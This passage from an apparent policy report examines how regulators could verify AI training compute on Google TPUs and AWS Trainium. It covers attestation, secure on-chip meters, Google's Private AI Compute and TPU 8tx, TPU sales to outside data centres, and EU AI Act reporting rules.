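3. The checker sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report that contains the fingerprints and the number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
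4. The checker uses the maker's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, then compares the fingerprints with reference values, which are the fingerprints of approved software.

Attestation could fix a weakness in the readings that Google's and Amazon's customers collect today. A customer has administrator rights on its rented machine, so it can stop or alter the monitoring software. If the customer started the machine from an approved image that included the software and allowed no administrator login, it could use attestation to prove this to a regulator.

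The fingerprints would still not show how much computing the machine had done. A developer could run the same approved training program on a full Ironwood pod for an hour or for 60 days, and the fingerprints would be identical. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the pod would perform about 6 × 10^22 operations in an hour and 9 × 10^25 in 60 days.

### What a secure meter would add

O'Gara and colleagues use the term "secure meter" for a counter that the chip's user cannot control or reset, except in permitted circumstances such as renewing a licence. Ordinary performance counters already count the right things, but users can reset them, which helps engineers time one part of a program. A developer near a legal threshold could also reset them halfway through a training run and report only the second half.

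A secure meter also has to keep its total when the power goes off. Flash memory can do this, but it wears out if the chip writes to it too often. If the chip saved its total only once an hour, a developer could cut the power just before each save and erase most of the record. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor that stores enough charge for one last save. The chip could also round its total up each time it restarts, so that frequent power cuts would increase the developer's recorded usage.

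The counter must also be large enough not to overflow. A 64-bit counter can reach about 1.8 × 10^19. If it counted every operation individually, an Ironwood chip running at its peak 8-bit rate would exceed that limit in about 67 minutes. The maker could avoid this by counting in units of a trillion operations or by using a longer counter.

The chip would then sign the total, its identity and a random number from the checker. In the earlier example of a 60-day run on 20,000 Ironwood chips, each chip's count should rise by about 9.6 × 10^21, and the checker would add up the increases to get 1.9 × 10^26. Nobody would have to estimate utilisation or ask which number format the developer had used, provided the meter counted operations in every format.

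The checker would still need a complete list of the chips. If the operator submitted readings from only half of them, every signature would be valid but the total would be about half the true figure. The meter would also count everything a chip did, including experiments and inference. To find the total for one model, attested software would have to record each chip's meter reading at the start and end of every job. O'Gara and colleagues say that how to combine trusted reports from so many chips is still a research question.

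Ansari compares three ways to build a meter into an accelerator. One would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each deducting from an allowance as the chip works. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Another would place a separate "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator in a sealed enclosure to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. The cheapest would adapt the chip's existing performance counters, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheat.

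Ansari classes all of these as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. Google and Amazon might deploy them faster in their own clouds, because they decide when to replace their fleets and do not have to persuade buyers.

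### Private AI Compute on Google's TPUs

Google has gone furthest with attestation in Private AI Compute, a service it announced in November 2025. Phones send it requests that need a larger Gemini model than the phone can run, and Google promises that nobody but the user can see the data, not even Google's own staff. The service runs on TPUs with protections that Google introduced with Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU.

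Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief, describes a version of the four steps. Each server leaves the factory with a key tied to Titan, a security chip Google designed. Attestation covers the software from the first code that anyone can change up to the operating system. Google's systems compare the results with internal reference values and give a secret key to each server that passes. Phones connect only to servers that can prove they have such a key.

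The phone therefore relies on Google's judgement of the TPU server. In the design, a central Google system called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and issues a token that other servers accept as proof. Borg Prime could approve a server that should have failed, and the phone would have no evidence of its own to contradict the approval.

Google hired NCC Group, which had earlier reviewed Nitro for AWS, to examine the service. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first 21 days went to the overall architecture, including the TPU platform. The consultants then examined several components in detail, including encrypted connections, the server that receives requests and the log of approved software. The review did not cover the AMD technology that protects the ordinary servers.

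Their public report lists 11 findings, with three rated medium, four low and four informational. Two of the medium findings were flaws that could let an attacker overload the service. The third was that someone might work out who had sent requests by comparing their timing. None of the findings concerned the TPU hardware, which the consultants do not describe testing.

The findings on auditing matter more for a compute regulator. Only Google and auditors it gives access to its internal systems could check whether parts of the service had been compromised. Google's instructions for tracing approved software did not explain how to verify the signing keys, so an auditor following them could have accepted software signed with a malicious key. At one point the consultants lacked permission to see how the servers handled crashes, so Google showed them over a shared screen.

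Anderson and colleagues were otherwise positive, concluding that Google had strongly limited the risk to users' data unless Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. They considered that exception unavoidable because whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a hidden way to extract data. Cryptography could in theory let a chip compute on data it cannot read, but AI inference requires millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks such methods can handle.

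The service protects users well against a dishonest employee, as Google intended. A regulator who wants to verify Google's compute figures worries about a decision by the company itself, and the review explicitly leaves that possibility open.

### TPU 8tx

On 9 November 2026 Google announced TPU 8tx, which will offer cloud customers confidential computing on TPUs. It uses the same accelerator as TPU 8t, Google's training chip. The main security change is in the host processor, the general-purpose chip that runs the server and sends work to the accelerators. TPU 8t has Google's own Axion processor, while TPU 8tx has an AMD EPYC.

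According to AMD, the system verifies each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. The customer's data and model stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit to the TPU, and the hardware isolates them while the TPU works. The system includes a second company's hardware, but AMD can vouch only for its own processor. Google designed the TPU, so a certificate of its identity would presumably have to come from Google.

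Neither company has explained how a customer could check any of this. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reported that attestation details were missing, along with the price, the pod size and an availability date. Google's website listed the system as "coming soon". The announcement also does not describe a signed count of operations.

Google's documentation did not yet reflect the announcement either. Google Cloud's Confidential VMs are virtual machines whose memory is hidden from the operator. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that, according to Google's documentation, customers could not currently attach TPUs to Confidential VMs. All the supported machines used AMD or Intel processors. Google Cloud had added a preview of a Confidential VM with an Nvidia GPU in June 2026, so its customers could try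 confidential computing on another company's accelerator before they could on Google's.

Even when TPU 8tx ships, it may not cover the training runs that regulators care about most. Google designed it for inference and small-scale training, and still offers TPU 8t for large-scale training. Private AI Compute is also for inference. If a developer trained a frontier model on TPU 8t, both the accelerator and the host processor would be Google designs.

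### Attestation on AWS

AWS has offered attestation since 2020 through Nitro Enclaves. An enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a customer creates from part of its own instance. The Nitro hypervisor takes a fingerprint of the enclave's software and signs a report, and the customer can trace the signature back to an AWS root certificate. Customers often use these reports to decide which enclaves can receive an encryption key, based on the program they run. An enclave cannot use an accelerator, so its report can't cover a training job on Trainium.

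In 2025 AWS extended attestation to whole instances, including those with accelerators. The customer builds a machine image with known fingerprints, and AWS signs a report of what the instance started. A developer could use this report to show that its Trainium instance was running unmodified Neuron monitoring tools. The checker would still rely on a figure that AWS's software calculates inside the instance, because the signed report covers the image and not the chip's arithmetic.

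In April 2024, AWS said it would extend its encrypted path to Trainium2, so that customers could load encrypted data into the accelerator and keep it away from their own staff as well as Amazon's. Trainium2 became generally available in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later, but AWS has not made clear publicly whether either included the full encrypted path. AWS previewed Trainium4 in December 2025, mainly giving targets for speed and memory, and that chip is not yet on general sale. AWS has not publicly described a way for customers to get a signed operation count from any of the three chips.

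A checker would want to know whether Amazon could make a Trainium chip report a false number. NCC Group's review of Nitro is little help, because it predates Trainium2 and concentrated on whether Amazon's staff could reach customers' data. Nitro's restrictions on staff don't settle the question either.

### What the maker could falsify

Suppose Google did build a secure meter into its TPUs, and each chip signed its count. A customer without Google's help would find it very hard to forge a reading. Google would have several options:

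- It could keep a copy of a chip's private key and use it to sign a lower number on an ordinary server.
- It could write firmware that skips some operations, then publish that firmware's fingerprint as an approved reference value.
- It could design the counting circuit to miss certain operations, such as those in one number format.
- It could certify a key that was never in a real chip and use it to sign whatever readings it liked.

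In each case the checker would follow all four steps of attestation and find nothing wrong. The signature would show that a key Google had certified signed the reading, and the fingerprints would match the values Google had published.

Generating keys inside the chip would make the first option harder. O'Gara and colleagues recommend it because a key that never exists outside the chip cannot be copied while being loaded. Google describes the keys in Private AI Compute as "factory-provisioned" but does not explain where they are generated. Generating keys inside the chip would not prevent the last option, because Google would still decide which public keys to certify. A regulator could send someone to the factory to record each chip's public key, and then accept only readings signed with the recorded keys.

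Nvidia could also do everything on this list with its GPUs. But when those GPUs are in Amazon's data centres, Amazon has no copy of Nvidia's keys. Faking a signed count would then require help from both companies, or a flaw that Amazon could exploit alone. So attestation would add more assurance to a reading from an Nvidia GPU on AWS than to one from a Trainium chip.

Amazon's physical possession of the GPUs still matters. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers did not design today's protected environments to withstand an untrusted operator who can open the machine unsupervised. An operator with a laboratory could try to extract a key or interfere with the chip's electrical signals. Seals and surprise inspections could help, since detecting tampering may be enough even if the checker can't prevent it.

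### Bringing in a second company

The AMD processor in TPU 8tx offers one way to reduce this dependence on Google. AMD issues its own keys, so a customer can get evidence about the host's software that doesn't depend only on Google's certificate. If the checker approved a small metering program to run on the host, the program could record each job the host sent to the TPUs and how long it took. It could then estimate the number of operations in each job from the job's compiled code, much as Google does when it measures its own fleet.

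Such a meter would miss some of what TPUs do, because they exchange data directly with one another during large jobs without going through the host. Google also writes the compiler and the library through which the host controls the TPU. The program would need to confirm that work couldn't reach the chips by another route, and only Google could supply most of that information. But to cheat, Google would have to falsify both the job records on an AMD processor and the readings from its own chip, and make them agree.

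AMD has a stake too, since it sells Google many processors. But it has less to gain than Google from a low compute figure for Gemini, and a customer or regulator can buy the same processor and test it. AMD's technology also has flaws. In April 2026, Google Cloud disclosed that it had addressed a vulnerability affecting Confidential VMs that used AMD's protections.

Apple has arranged a stronger version of this for its own users. In June 2026 it announced that it would run some of its most demanding AI features on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises attestation from at least two roots of trust, supplied by independent companies, wherever a compromised component could leak users' data. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, from which nobody can delete entries. Apple's devices accept only software that the company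 has approved.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists hardware from several companies, including Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan chips. Apple and Google also built open-source host software, which outsiders can inspect. Apple had the bargaining power to ask for these arrangements and a strong reason to distrust any single supplier, including Google. A regulator could ask for something similar before accepting a signed compute count.

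Apple's system does not measure how much computing took place, and it uses Nvidia GPUs rather than TPUs. Neither company gave a reason for that choice in its announcement, so it is not evidence that TPUs failed a security test. But the most thorough example of independent attestation in Google's cloud relies on accelerators that Google did not make.

A company other than Google can also judge the evidence. According to Google Cloud, Google's ordinary attestation service compares a machine's report with approved values and Google's internal security policies, then signs the result. Customers of Confidential Space, a Google service for sensitive work, can use Intel's verification service instead, a combination NCC Group tested in 2025. Intel can verify its own processors because it knows what a genuine one should report. To judge a TPU, it would need Google's certificates and reference values,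 so it would be repeating what Google had told it.

### Open designs, public logs and outside reviews

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that starts a measured boot and protects the keys. Google helped start both. Ansari notes that the researchers who proposed the sealed guarantee processor recommend building it from one of these designs. Anyone, including people with no business ties to Google or Amazon, could then check the design for mistakes or hidden features.

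An open design does not prove that the finished chip follows it. An inspector could cut open a random sample of chips and photograph the circuits with an electron microscope, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that modern chips have so many layers and such small features that hidden changes are difficult to find. A small root of trust would be much easier to examine this way than a whole accelerator.

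Even an open root of trust would sign whatever number reached it. If the counting circuit missed a fifth of the operations, the root of trust would certify the wrong total. The maker would therefore also have to open the design of the counter and its connection to the root of trust. It could keep the rest of the chip's design secret. O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting disclosure to the monitoring mechanism, partly to protect chip designers' intellectual property.

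Google already publishes fingerprints of the programs in Private AI Compute in a public log before they handle requests. If it did the same for a TPU's metering firmware, and the chips accurately reported the fingerprint of the firmware they were running, Google could not secretly give a regulator one version to test and use another for Gemini. But the log would not show whether the firmware undercounted, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal what a program does.

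For that reason Apple publishes the programs themselves, and offers researchers access to live machines in a research mode. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from Private AI Compute, but had not done so when it launched the service. Anderson and colleagues also found that some configuration files might affect security without appearing in the log. Such a file could determine which operations a meter counts, so the log would have to include it.

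Outside reviewers could connect these pieces by reading the firmware, examining the counter's design and running jobs of known size on chips they picked at random. They would need more access than NCC Group had, and would have to return whenever Google changed the firmware. A regulator would also want to choose the reviewers itself, since Google and Amazon each chose and paid the reviewers of their own systems.

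Even with all of these measures, Google could design a false counter, but it would have to hide the fault from people who had seen the plans, the code and samples of the finished chip, which is much harder than changing a number in a database. A meter would still be easier to trust if it came from a company that did not also operate the chips and train models on them.

### Hiding the work from the company that meters it

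Confidential computing weakens the strongest argument for central metering. Google can easily measure its TPU customers' computing because its collector sends their utilisation data to Google by default. TPU 8tx is meant to keep customers' work private from the operator, but frequent utilisation readings reveal something about that work. Someone who sees a reading every second may be able to work out how long each training step takes, when a run has crashed and when it has finished.

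In Private AI Compute, Google blocks data from leaving the protected servers by default, including through monitoring tools and logs. To get usage statistics, it adds noise and combines many users' data so that it receives only anonymous totals. A regulator who asked for one customer's utilisation under such rules would be asking for the kind of detail the rules are meant to withhold.

Google would keep its allocation records, because it would still have to assign the chips and bill for them. From those records it could still calculate the most computing a customer might have done. Power meters outside the servers would work as before. But Google would lose the readings from inside the customer's machine that narrow the estimate and that classifiers use to tell training from inference.

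A signed count could resolve much of this conflict by revealing one number and keeping the rest private. The chip could encrypt that number so that only the regulator could read it, and Google would pass it on without learning the total. The regulator could then add up Anthropic's totals from Google and Amazon without either company learning how much business the other had.

The developer would want to be sure that the reports carried nothing else, because a dishonest chipmaker could hide pieces of a model in the last digits of the counts or in the signatures. The amount would be small if the chips reported rarely. If each of 20,000 chips sent an 8-byte count and a 64-byte signature every day for 60 days, the messages would total about 86 megabytes. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, roughly 9,000 times as much. If the chips reported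 every second, the messages could hold the whole model in about six and a half days.

Less frequent reports would also reveal less about how the developer works, but the regulator would learn of a problem later. A developer with a full Ironwood pod can reach 10^25 operations in under a week, so a monthly count might not show that it had passed the threshold until several weeks afterwards. A daily count would show it within a day.

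This conflict hardly arises when Google trains Gemini, because Google has no need to hide the work from itself. It can collect whatever readings it likes and decide what to show a regulator. The main use of a signed count there would be to stop Google from revising the number later, but that would help only if someone other than Google had reason to trust the meter and the key.

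## What changes when the chips run in buyers' data centres

In 2026 Google began selling TPU systems that run in other companies' data centres, and Amazon plans to start selling Trainium at the end of 2027. A sale gives a second firm a record of how many chips exist and lets someone other than Google test them. But it also moves the record of what the chips did from the cloud operator to whoever runs them. The best-known buyers of TPUs, Anthropic and Meta, are AI developers.

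### How Google began to sell TPUs

On 29 April 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google would deliver TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers" (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). He said demand was growing from AI laboratories, capital markets firms and users of high-performance computing, some of whom wanted the chips in their own buildings. He added that selling more chips gave Google economies of scale.

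Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in July that deliveries of TPU systems had started in the second quarter. She expected the vast majority of the revenue from existing agreements to arrive in 2027 (Constellation Research, *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*, 2026). She did not name the customers or describe the commercial terms, according to the trade publication Network World. In October, Alphabet gave TPU system sales as one reason Google Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*, 2026). Its latest quarterly report mentions only a limited number of supply contracts, according to Hardwareluxx's *Amazon plant Verkauf von KI-Chips*.

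More is public about Anthropic than about any other customer. Google Cloud (2026) announced in April that Anthropic would get multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, partly through Google's cloud and partly as TPUs supplied through Broadcom. Jander, in *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service*, puts the total at 3.5 gigawatts, mostly in the United States. Google Cloud did not say how much would come by each route, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's TPU use Google will be able to log.

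Google also made a deal with Fluidstack, a young data-centre company, to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic. It guaranteed billions of dollars of leases and debt tied to the sites involved, according to the technology news site The Information. Google had earlier discussed hosting TPUs with other cloud companies, including CoreWeave and Crusoe, but those talks mostly did not lead to deals. Executives at CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, which all depend heavily on Nvidia, told The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon.

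Meta moved more gradually. Data Center Frontier's *Google’s TPU Roadmap* summarised earlier reports that Meta would lease TPUs from 2026 and might buy systems from 2027. In October 2026 the chips were already serving AI models in Meta's own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

Google has also created a new operator, a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone that will rent out TPUs, starting with 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027. Blackstone is investing an initial $5 billion and will own most of the company, but Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who has worked at Google since 2003, will run it. The 500 megawatts would power about 450,000 Ironwood chips, assuming 1.1 kilowatts per chip as in the earlier power example. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, they could perform 10^25 operations in a little over three hours.

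### Amazon's plan for Trainium

Amazon has moved more slowly than Google. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in an April 2026 letter to shareholders that the company earned money from its chips only through EC2, its service for renting computers. He thought it "quite possible we'll sell racks of them to third parties in the future". *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July he saw a "real chance" of selling Trainium to data centres that Amazon does not operate.

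In October he told analysts that customers kept asking for Trainium outside AWS and that Amazon intended to offer it there in late 2027. The news site Infobae pointed out that this was a statement of intent, since Amazon had published no prices and no way to order. Hardwareluxx cites a Bloomberg report that the first products will be complete Trainium systems, ready to run in a customer's data centre.

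Amazon could already place Trainium chips outside its own buildings while keeping control of them. In December 2025 AWS introduced AI Factories, in which it installs Trainium or Nvidia systems in a customer's data centre and the customer supplies the space and electricity. Garman said the installation works "like a private AWS region", according to TechTarget.

### Who runs the machines

The owner of a data centre need not hold the usage records. In an AI Factory, the machines are in the customer's data centre, but AWS's systems assign the chips and log who had them, much as they would in an AWS data centre. If the customer bought the same racks and ran them itself, it would assign the chips and keep the log.

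The table compares three arrangements. Its entries for the AI Factory are based on the assumption that AWS uses its ordinary cloud software there, since AWS has not published a separate description of the monitoring.

| | Maker's site, run by the maker | Buyer's site, run by the maker | Buyer's site, run by the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic rents TPUs in Google Cloud | A company has Trainium in an AWS AI Factory | Meta runs TPUs in its own data centre |
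| Who logs which job had which chips | Google | AWS | Meta |
| Who gets the utilisation readings | Anthropic, and Google unless Anthropic stops the collector | The customer, and AWS if the customer sends them | Meta; Google has not said whether it gets a copy |
| Who can meter the electricity independently of the maker | The electricity company | The customer and the electricity company | Meta and the electricity company |
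| Who can count the chips | Google | AWS and the customer | Google, from its sales records, and Meta |

An AI Factory is therefore somewhat easier to check than an AWS data centre. The customer can count the racks and read its own electricity meter, so AWS could not easily omit half the racks from a report without the customer's help. If the customer shared the installation, it still could not learn from these checks what the other users did.

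In some arrangements, it is less clear who has the logs. Ashkenazi said in July that Google would use more third-party capacity while it built up its own. Google still keeps the logs if it rents buildings and fills them with its own machines, but if it rents machines that another company runs, that company has logs too. At the Fluidstack sites, a regulator would need to know whether Fluidstack or Anthropic assigns the chips, because another company could confirm Anthropic's hours only if Fluidstack assigns the chips.

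The chips may belong to yet another company. The Information reported that Google had discussed special-purpose companies that would borrow money, buy TPUs and lease them to customers. The lenders would want to confirm that the chips existed, and might send someone to count them, but they would care much less whether the chips were used to train models or to serve them.

### Whether readings return to Google

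Google does not appear to have publicly described the monitoring software it supplies with the TPUs it sells, or said what readings, if any, it receives from them. It has published information about the tools for writing and running models. In July, Pichai (2026) listed support for two programming frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, and for vLLM and SGLang, which serve finished models to users, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, also lists TorchTPU, which connects PyTorch to the chips. A buyer could use all of these tools without sending Google any readings.

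Google receives a copy of its cloud customers' readings by default, but that default would not automatically apply in a buyer's own data centre. A buyer can choose its own operating system, does not need a Google Cloud project to run its own hardware, and could keep the machines off the internet. Whether Google received any readings would depend on the sales contract.

Google and its buyers have reasons to want different contracts. Google has to diagnose faults in a complicated system that few others know how to repair, and utilisation and error readings would help. Meta competes with Google and would not want Google to see how busy Meta's chips are, or when a training run starts and stops. A trading firm might be even more protective. A possible compromise is to send Google readings only when something breaks, which would be enough for repairs but not for adding up a year's computing.

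Google would keep some influence over the metering even if it received no data. The buyer will probably still need Google's libtpu, the library through which programs use a TPU, and Google can update that library to change how it calculates utilisation. The buyer could at least decline the update, or run the old and new versions on the same job and compare the results.

Nvidia has always sold chips that other companies run, and its monitoring software suggests how a maker might get readings back from them. In December 2025 it announced optional software for monitoring large groups of its GPUs. The operator installs a small program on its own servers that sends readings such as utilisation, power draw and errors to an online service hosted by Nvidia, where the operator can view all its sites together. Nvidia said it would publish the program's source code so that others could see what it collects.

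A similar service for TPUs could give Google a second copy of Meta's readings. Meta could not change that copy if it later decided that a training run was too close to a threshold, and Google, as a competitor, would have little reason to help Meta hide anything. This would be better evidence about Meta's training than Google's database is about Gemini's, because no other company has a copy of that database.

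But optional monitoring depends on the operator's cooperation. A developer that planned to understate its computing could install the program on only some of its servers, or on none. With administrator rights on the machines, it could also try to feed the program false readings, as a cloud customer could with Google's collector. Nvidia's software can help a regulator confirm an honest operator's figures, but a missing reading would prove little unless a law or contract required the operator to send it.

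### Chips sold and hours used

A sale makes it easier to check how many chips a developer has. Google records revenue from the chips and Meta records an asset, and each company has its own auditors. For Anthropic's purchases, Broadcom also has a record. Google could more easily leave a warehouse of its own TPUs out of a report than TPUs it had sold to Meta, because Meta's accounts could contradict the report.

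Sales figures could give the public a rough count of the TPUs delivered. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027 and to earn $84 billion from them, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. That is about $26 billion per gigawatt, or about 35,000 chips per billion dollars if each chip draws 1.1 kilowatts. If Alphabet reported TPU revenue separately each quarter, outsiders could estimate deliveries to within perhaps a factor of two. Prices differ between customers, and Ashkenazi has warned that the revenue will rise and fall with shipping dates.

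Checking what the chips did becomes harder. When Meta rents TPUs, Google records which chips it used and for how many hours. If Meta buys the TPUs instead, Google's record ends at delivery. Meta is then both operator and developer, as Google is with Gemini, and Meta schedules the jobs and keeps the only log of them. Heim and colleagues propose using cloud operators as intermediaries, but at such a site the only operator is the developer itself.

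Suppose Meta uses 20,000 Ironwood chips. If it rents them for 30 days, a regulator can calculate from Google's allocation record, without utilisation readings, that they performed at most about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. If it buys them, the chips are available all year, and the maximum calculated from the sales record is 2.9 × 10^27 for the year, twelve times as high. A regulator could still use the sales record to rule out small buyers, but any buyer with a few hundred chips could pass 10^25 operations within a year, and the regulator would need the buyer's own records to find out whether it had.

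Selling TPUs also splits the records of a developer's TPU use between companies, much as using several clouds already splits the records of its total compute use. When TPUs were available only through Google's cloud, Google could have given a regulator a figure for all of Anthropic's TPU use. Once some of those TPUs run at sites that Google does not operate, the regulator would have to ask Anthropic or Fluidstack for the rest and make sure that all the figures used the same definition of utilisation.

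This is still a smaller problem than the one with Nvidia GPUs. Google has few buyers, and companies such as CoreWeave are reluctant to operate TPUs, which keeps the number of operators down. A regulator could plausibly agree on one definition with Google, Meta, Fluidstack and Blackstone's company. That would become harder if Google began selling through distributors, or if the first buyers resold their chips after a few years. Google could then no longer tell from its own inventory where every TPU was.

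A buyer also gets physical access to the chips, which a cloud customer never has. A developer that wanted to understate its computing could then tamper with them in the ways O'Gara and colleagues warn about, such as interfering with a chip's electrical signals. A secure meter in a TPU sold to Meta would have to withstand tampering by Meta's engineers as well as by its software. If the same TPU were in Google's cloud, Google would be able to tamper with the meter but Meta would not.

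### Testing a TPU outside Google

The main benefit for an outside checker is that a laboratory could examine a TPU on its own premises. It could disconnect the machine from the internet, run jobs of known size and compare the counter readings with its own clock and power meter. Google would not know when the tests took place and could not adjust the machines in response. As with Nvidia GPUs, the checker would not have to rely on the chip's maker for reference measurements.

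Such tests would also improve the electricity check at Google's own sites. In the earlier example of 20,000 Ironwood chips, a 10% error in the expected power draw let Google hide about 2,900 working chips. If laboratory measurements of real TPUs cut the error to 3%, Google could hide only about 860. In 60 days, those chips could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold.

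A checker with enough TPUs could also rerun part of a Gemini training run without using Google's machines. In the earlier example, the rerun would occupy 1,000 Ironwood chips, about a ninth of a pod, for 26 days. The checker would still depend on Google's compiler, but it could inspect the machines, choose the data and stop the system from looking up a stored answer.

All of this requires access to the chips. An independent laboratory can buy a single Nvidia GPU from a reseller, but Google sells complete systems to customers it selects. For now, a laboratory would probably have to work inside the data centre of a buyer such as Meta, with the buyer's permission and perhaps Google's. The buyer might refuse, since it would gain little from helping a regulator calibrate the meter. A government could also buy a system itself. The TPU 8tx is meant partly for government agencies, according to RTTNews'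 *Google Unveils Two New AI Chips To Challenge Nvidia* (2026), although Google has presented it as a cloud product.

The results would apply to Google's own fleet only if the chips there had the same design and ran the same firmware. A laboratory could compare the firmware's fingerprint with one from a chip in Google's data centre, but it would have to rely on Google to supply the second fingerprint. An inspector could avoid this reliance by picking a few chips at random from a site where Google trains Gemini and taking them to the laboratory.

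### How many chips will leave

Network World reported in July that Google still keeps most of its TPUs, either for its own products or to rent out. Pichai said on the call that Google's first priority was to allocate what it needed to compete at the frontier of AI development. The chips that train Gemini are therefore among the last that Google would sell, and Google remains their maker and operator as well as Gemini's developer.

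The share of TPUs held outside Google could grow quickly. Morgan Stanley expected Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026, or about 270,000 chips at 1.1 kilowatts each. It forecast sales of 3.2 gigawatts for 2027, or about 2.9 million chips at the same power. In H100-equivalents, the 2027 sales would be nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of all the TPUs Google held in mid-2026. Google is also expanding its own fleet, so it could sell that many and still have more than all its customers combined.

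Amazon has a financial reason to limit its chip sales. The chipmaker TSMC can produce only so many advanced chips a year, and Amazon cannot rent out the ones it sells. Jassy told analysts that a sale brings in revenue at once, but that a chip in Amazon's own cloud earns more in total because it works for five or six years. Amazon will probably review the balance between selling and renting every year. Jassy also described selling chips as a very different business from running a cloud. Amazon has not yet said who would hold the administrator rights on a Trainium system it sold, or whether AWS would receive any readings from it.

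## What regulators and auditors can ask of the cloud operator

Under the EU AI Act, the company that develops a model and offers it in Europe has to report the computing used to train it. This duty doesn't apply to a cloud operator that only rents out the chips, so when Anthropic trains Claude on Google's TPUs, only Anthropic has to report. Google has to report the computing used to train Gemini because it develops that model.

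### The duty to report

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations in training, or after learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain this duty. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Because developers reserve their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep track of their use and notify the Commission if the total later rises above it.

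The notification must give the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the developer estimated it. If the developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine. But the Commission would first have to learn that the model had passed the threshold, and the Act does not require a cloud operator to report this.

The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance, asks for more detail, including the number of "hardware days" (one chip running for one day) and the method behind the compute figure. The developer has to give these details to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, only if the office requests them. The office could use them to calculate average utilisation and check whether it was plausible. But the form accepts hardware days to one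 significant figure. A full Ironwood pod running for 30 days uses 276,480 hardware days, and the developer could report that, or any number from 250,000 to 350,000, as 3 × 10^5.

The form also has a field for the amount of energy used in training. A developer may enter "N/A" if it lacks essential information from its cloud or hardware supplier, but it must explain what kind of information is missing.

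### How the Commission counts

The Commission describes the two calculations used in the earlier examples. The hardware-based method starts from chip-hours and utilisation, and the architecture-based method starts from the model's parameters and training tokens. Developers may use either method, or another, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

The architecture-based method needs no data from the cloud operator. The hardware-based method needs a utilisation figure, which the developer can read from its own machines or assume. In one worked example, the Commission takes 370,000 GPU-hours from a model's published description, assumes the H100s ran at 50% of their peak rate, and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

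The 30% margin matters most near the threshold. A developer that really used 1.2 × 10^25 operations could report 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold but within the margin. The Commission expects a best estimate and a record of the assumptions, so developers should not simply pick the lowest number in the range. But an outside checker would struggle to show that a developer had deliberately chosen low assumptions.

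The Commission also counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. It lets developers leave out calculations they repeat to save memory, tests of the finished model, and experiments that improve the model only through what staff learn from them. A meter built into the chip would count all of this excluded work, so its total could be well above the legal figure even if the developer reported honestly.

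Some work that looks like inference does count toward the threshold. Developers often use a model to write training data for another model. If that data is not public, they have to count the computing used to generate it, including any text they throw away. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, and keeps a tenth of them. If training on all its data takes another 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.2 × 10^25. Counting only the text it kept would give 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Google's or Amazon's records could show that the chips were generating text, but not whether the developer later trained on it.

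The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, covers the difficulty of verifying declared and undeclared training runs and the need for standard methods.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, order a developer to withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum fine would be €9 billion.

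*Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a model's provider, usually its developer, for any information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission can fine the provider for incorrect or misleading answers. The article does not mention the provider's cloud operator.

The Commission can probably get more of the operator's records for Gemini than for Claude. Google both provides Gemini and runs the chips, so a request could cover its allocation records and its measurements of its own fleet, though Google would extract them itself. For Claude, the Commission could ask Anthropic for its invoices, training logs and utilisation readings, but it could only ask Google and Amazon to volunteer their own copies, because it could not use Article 91 to compel them.

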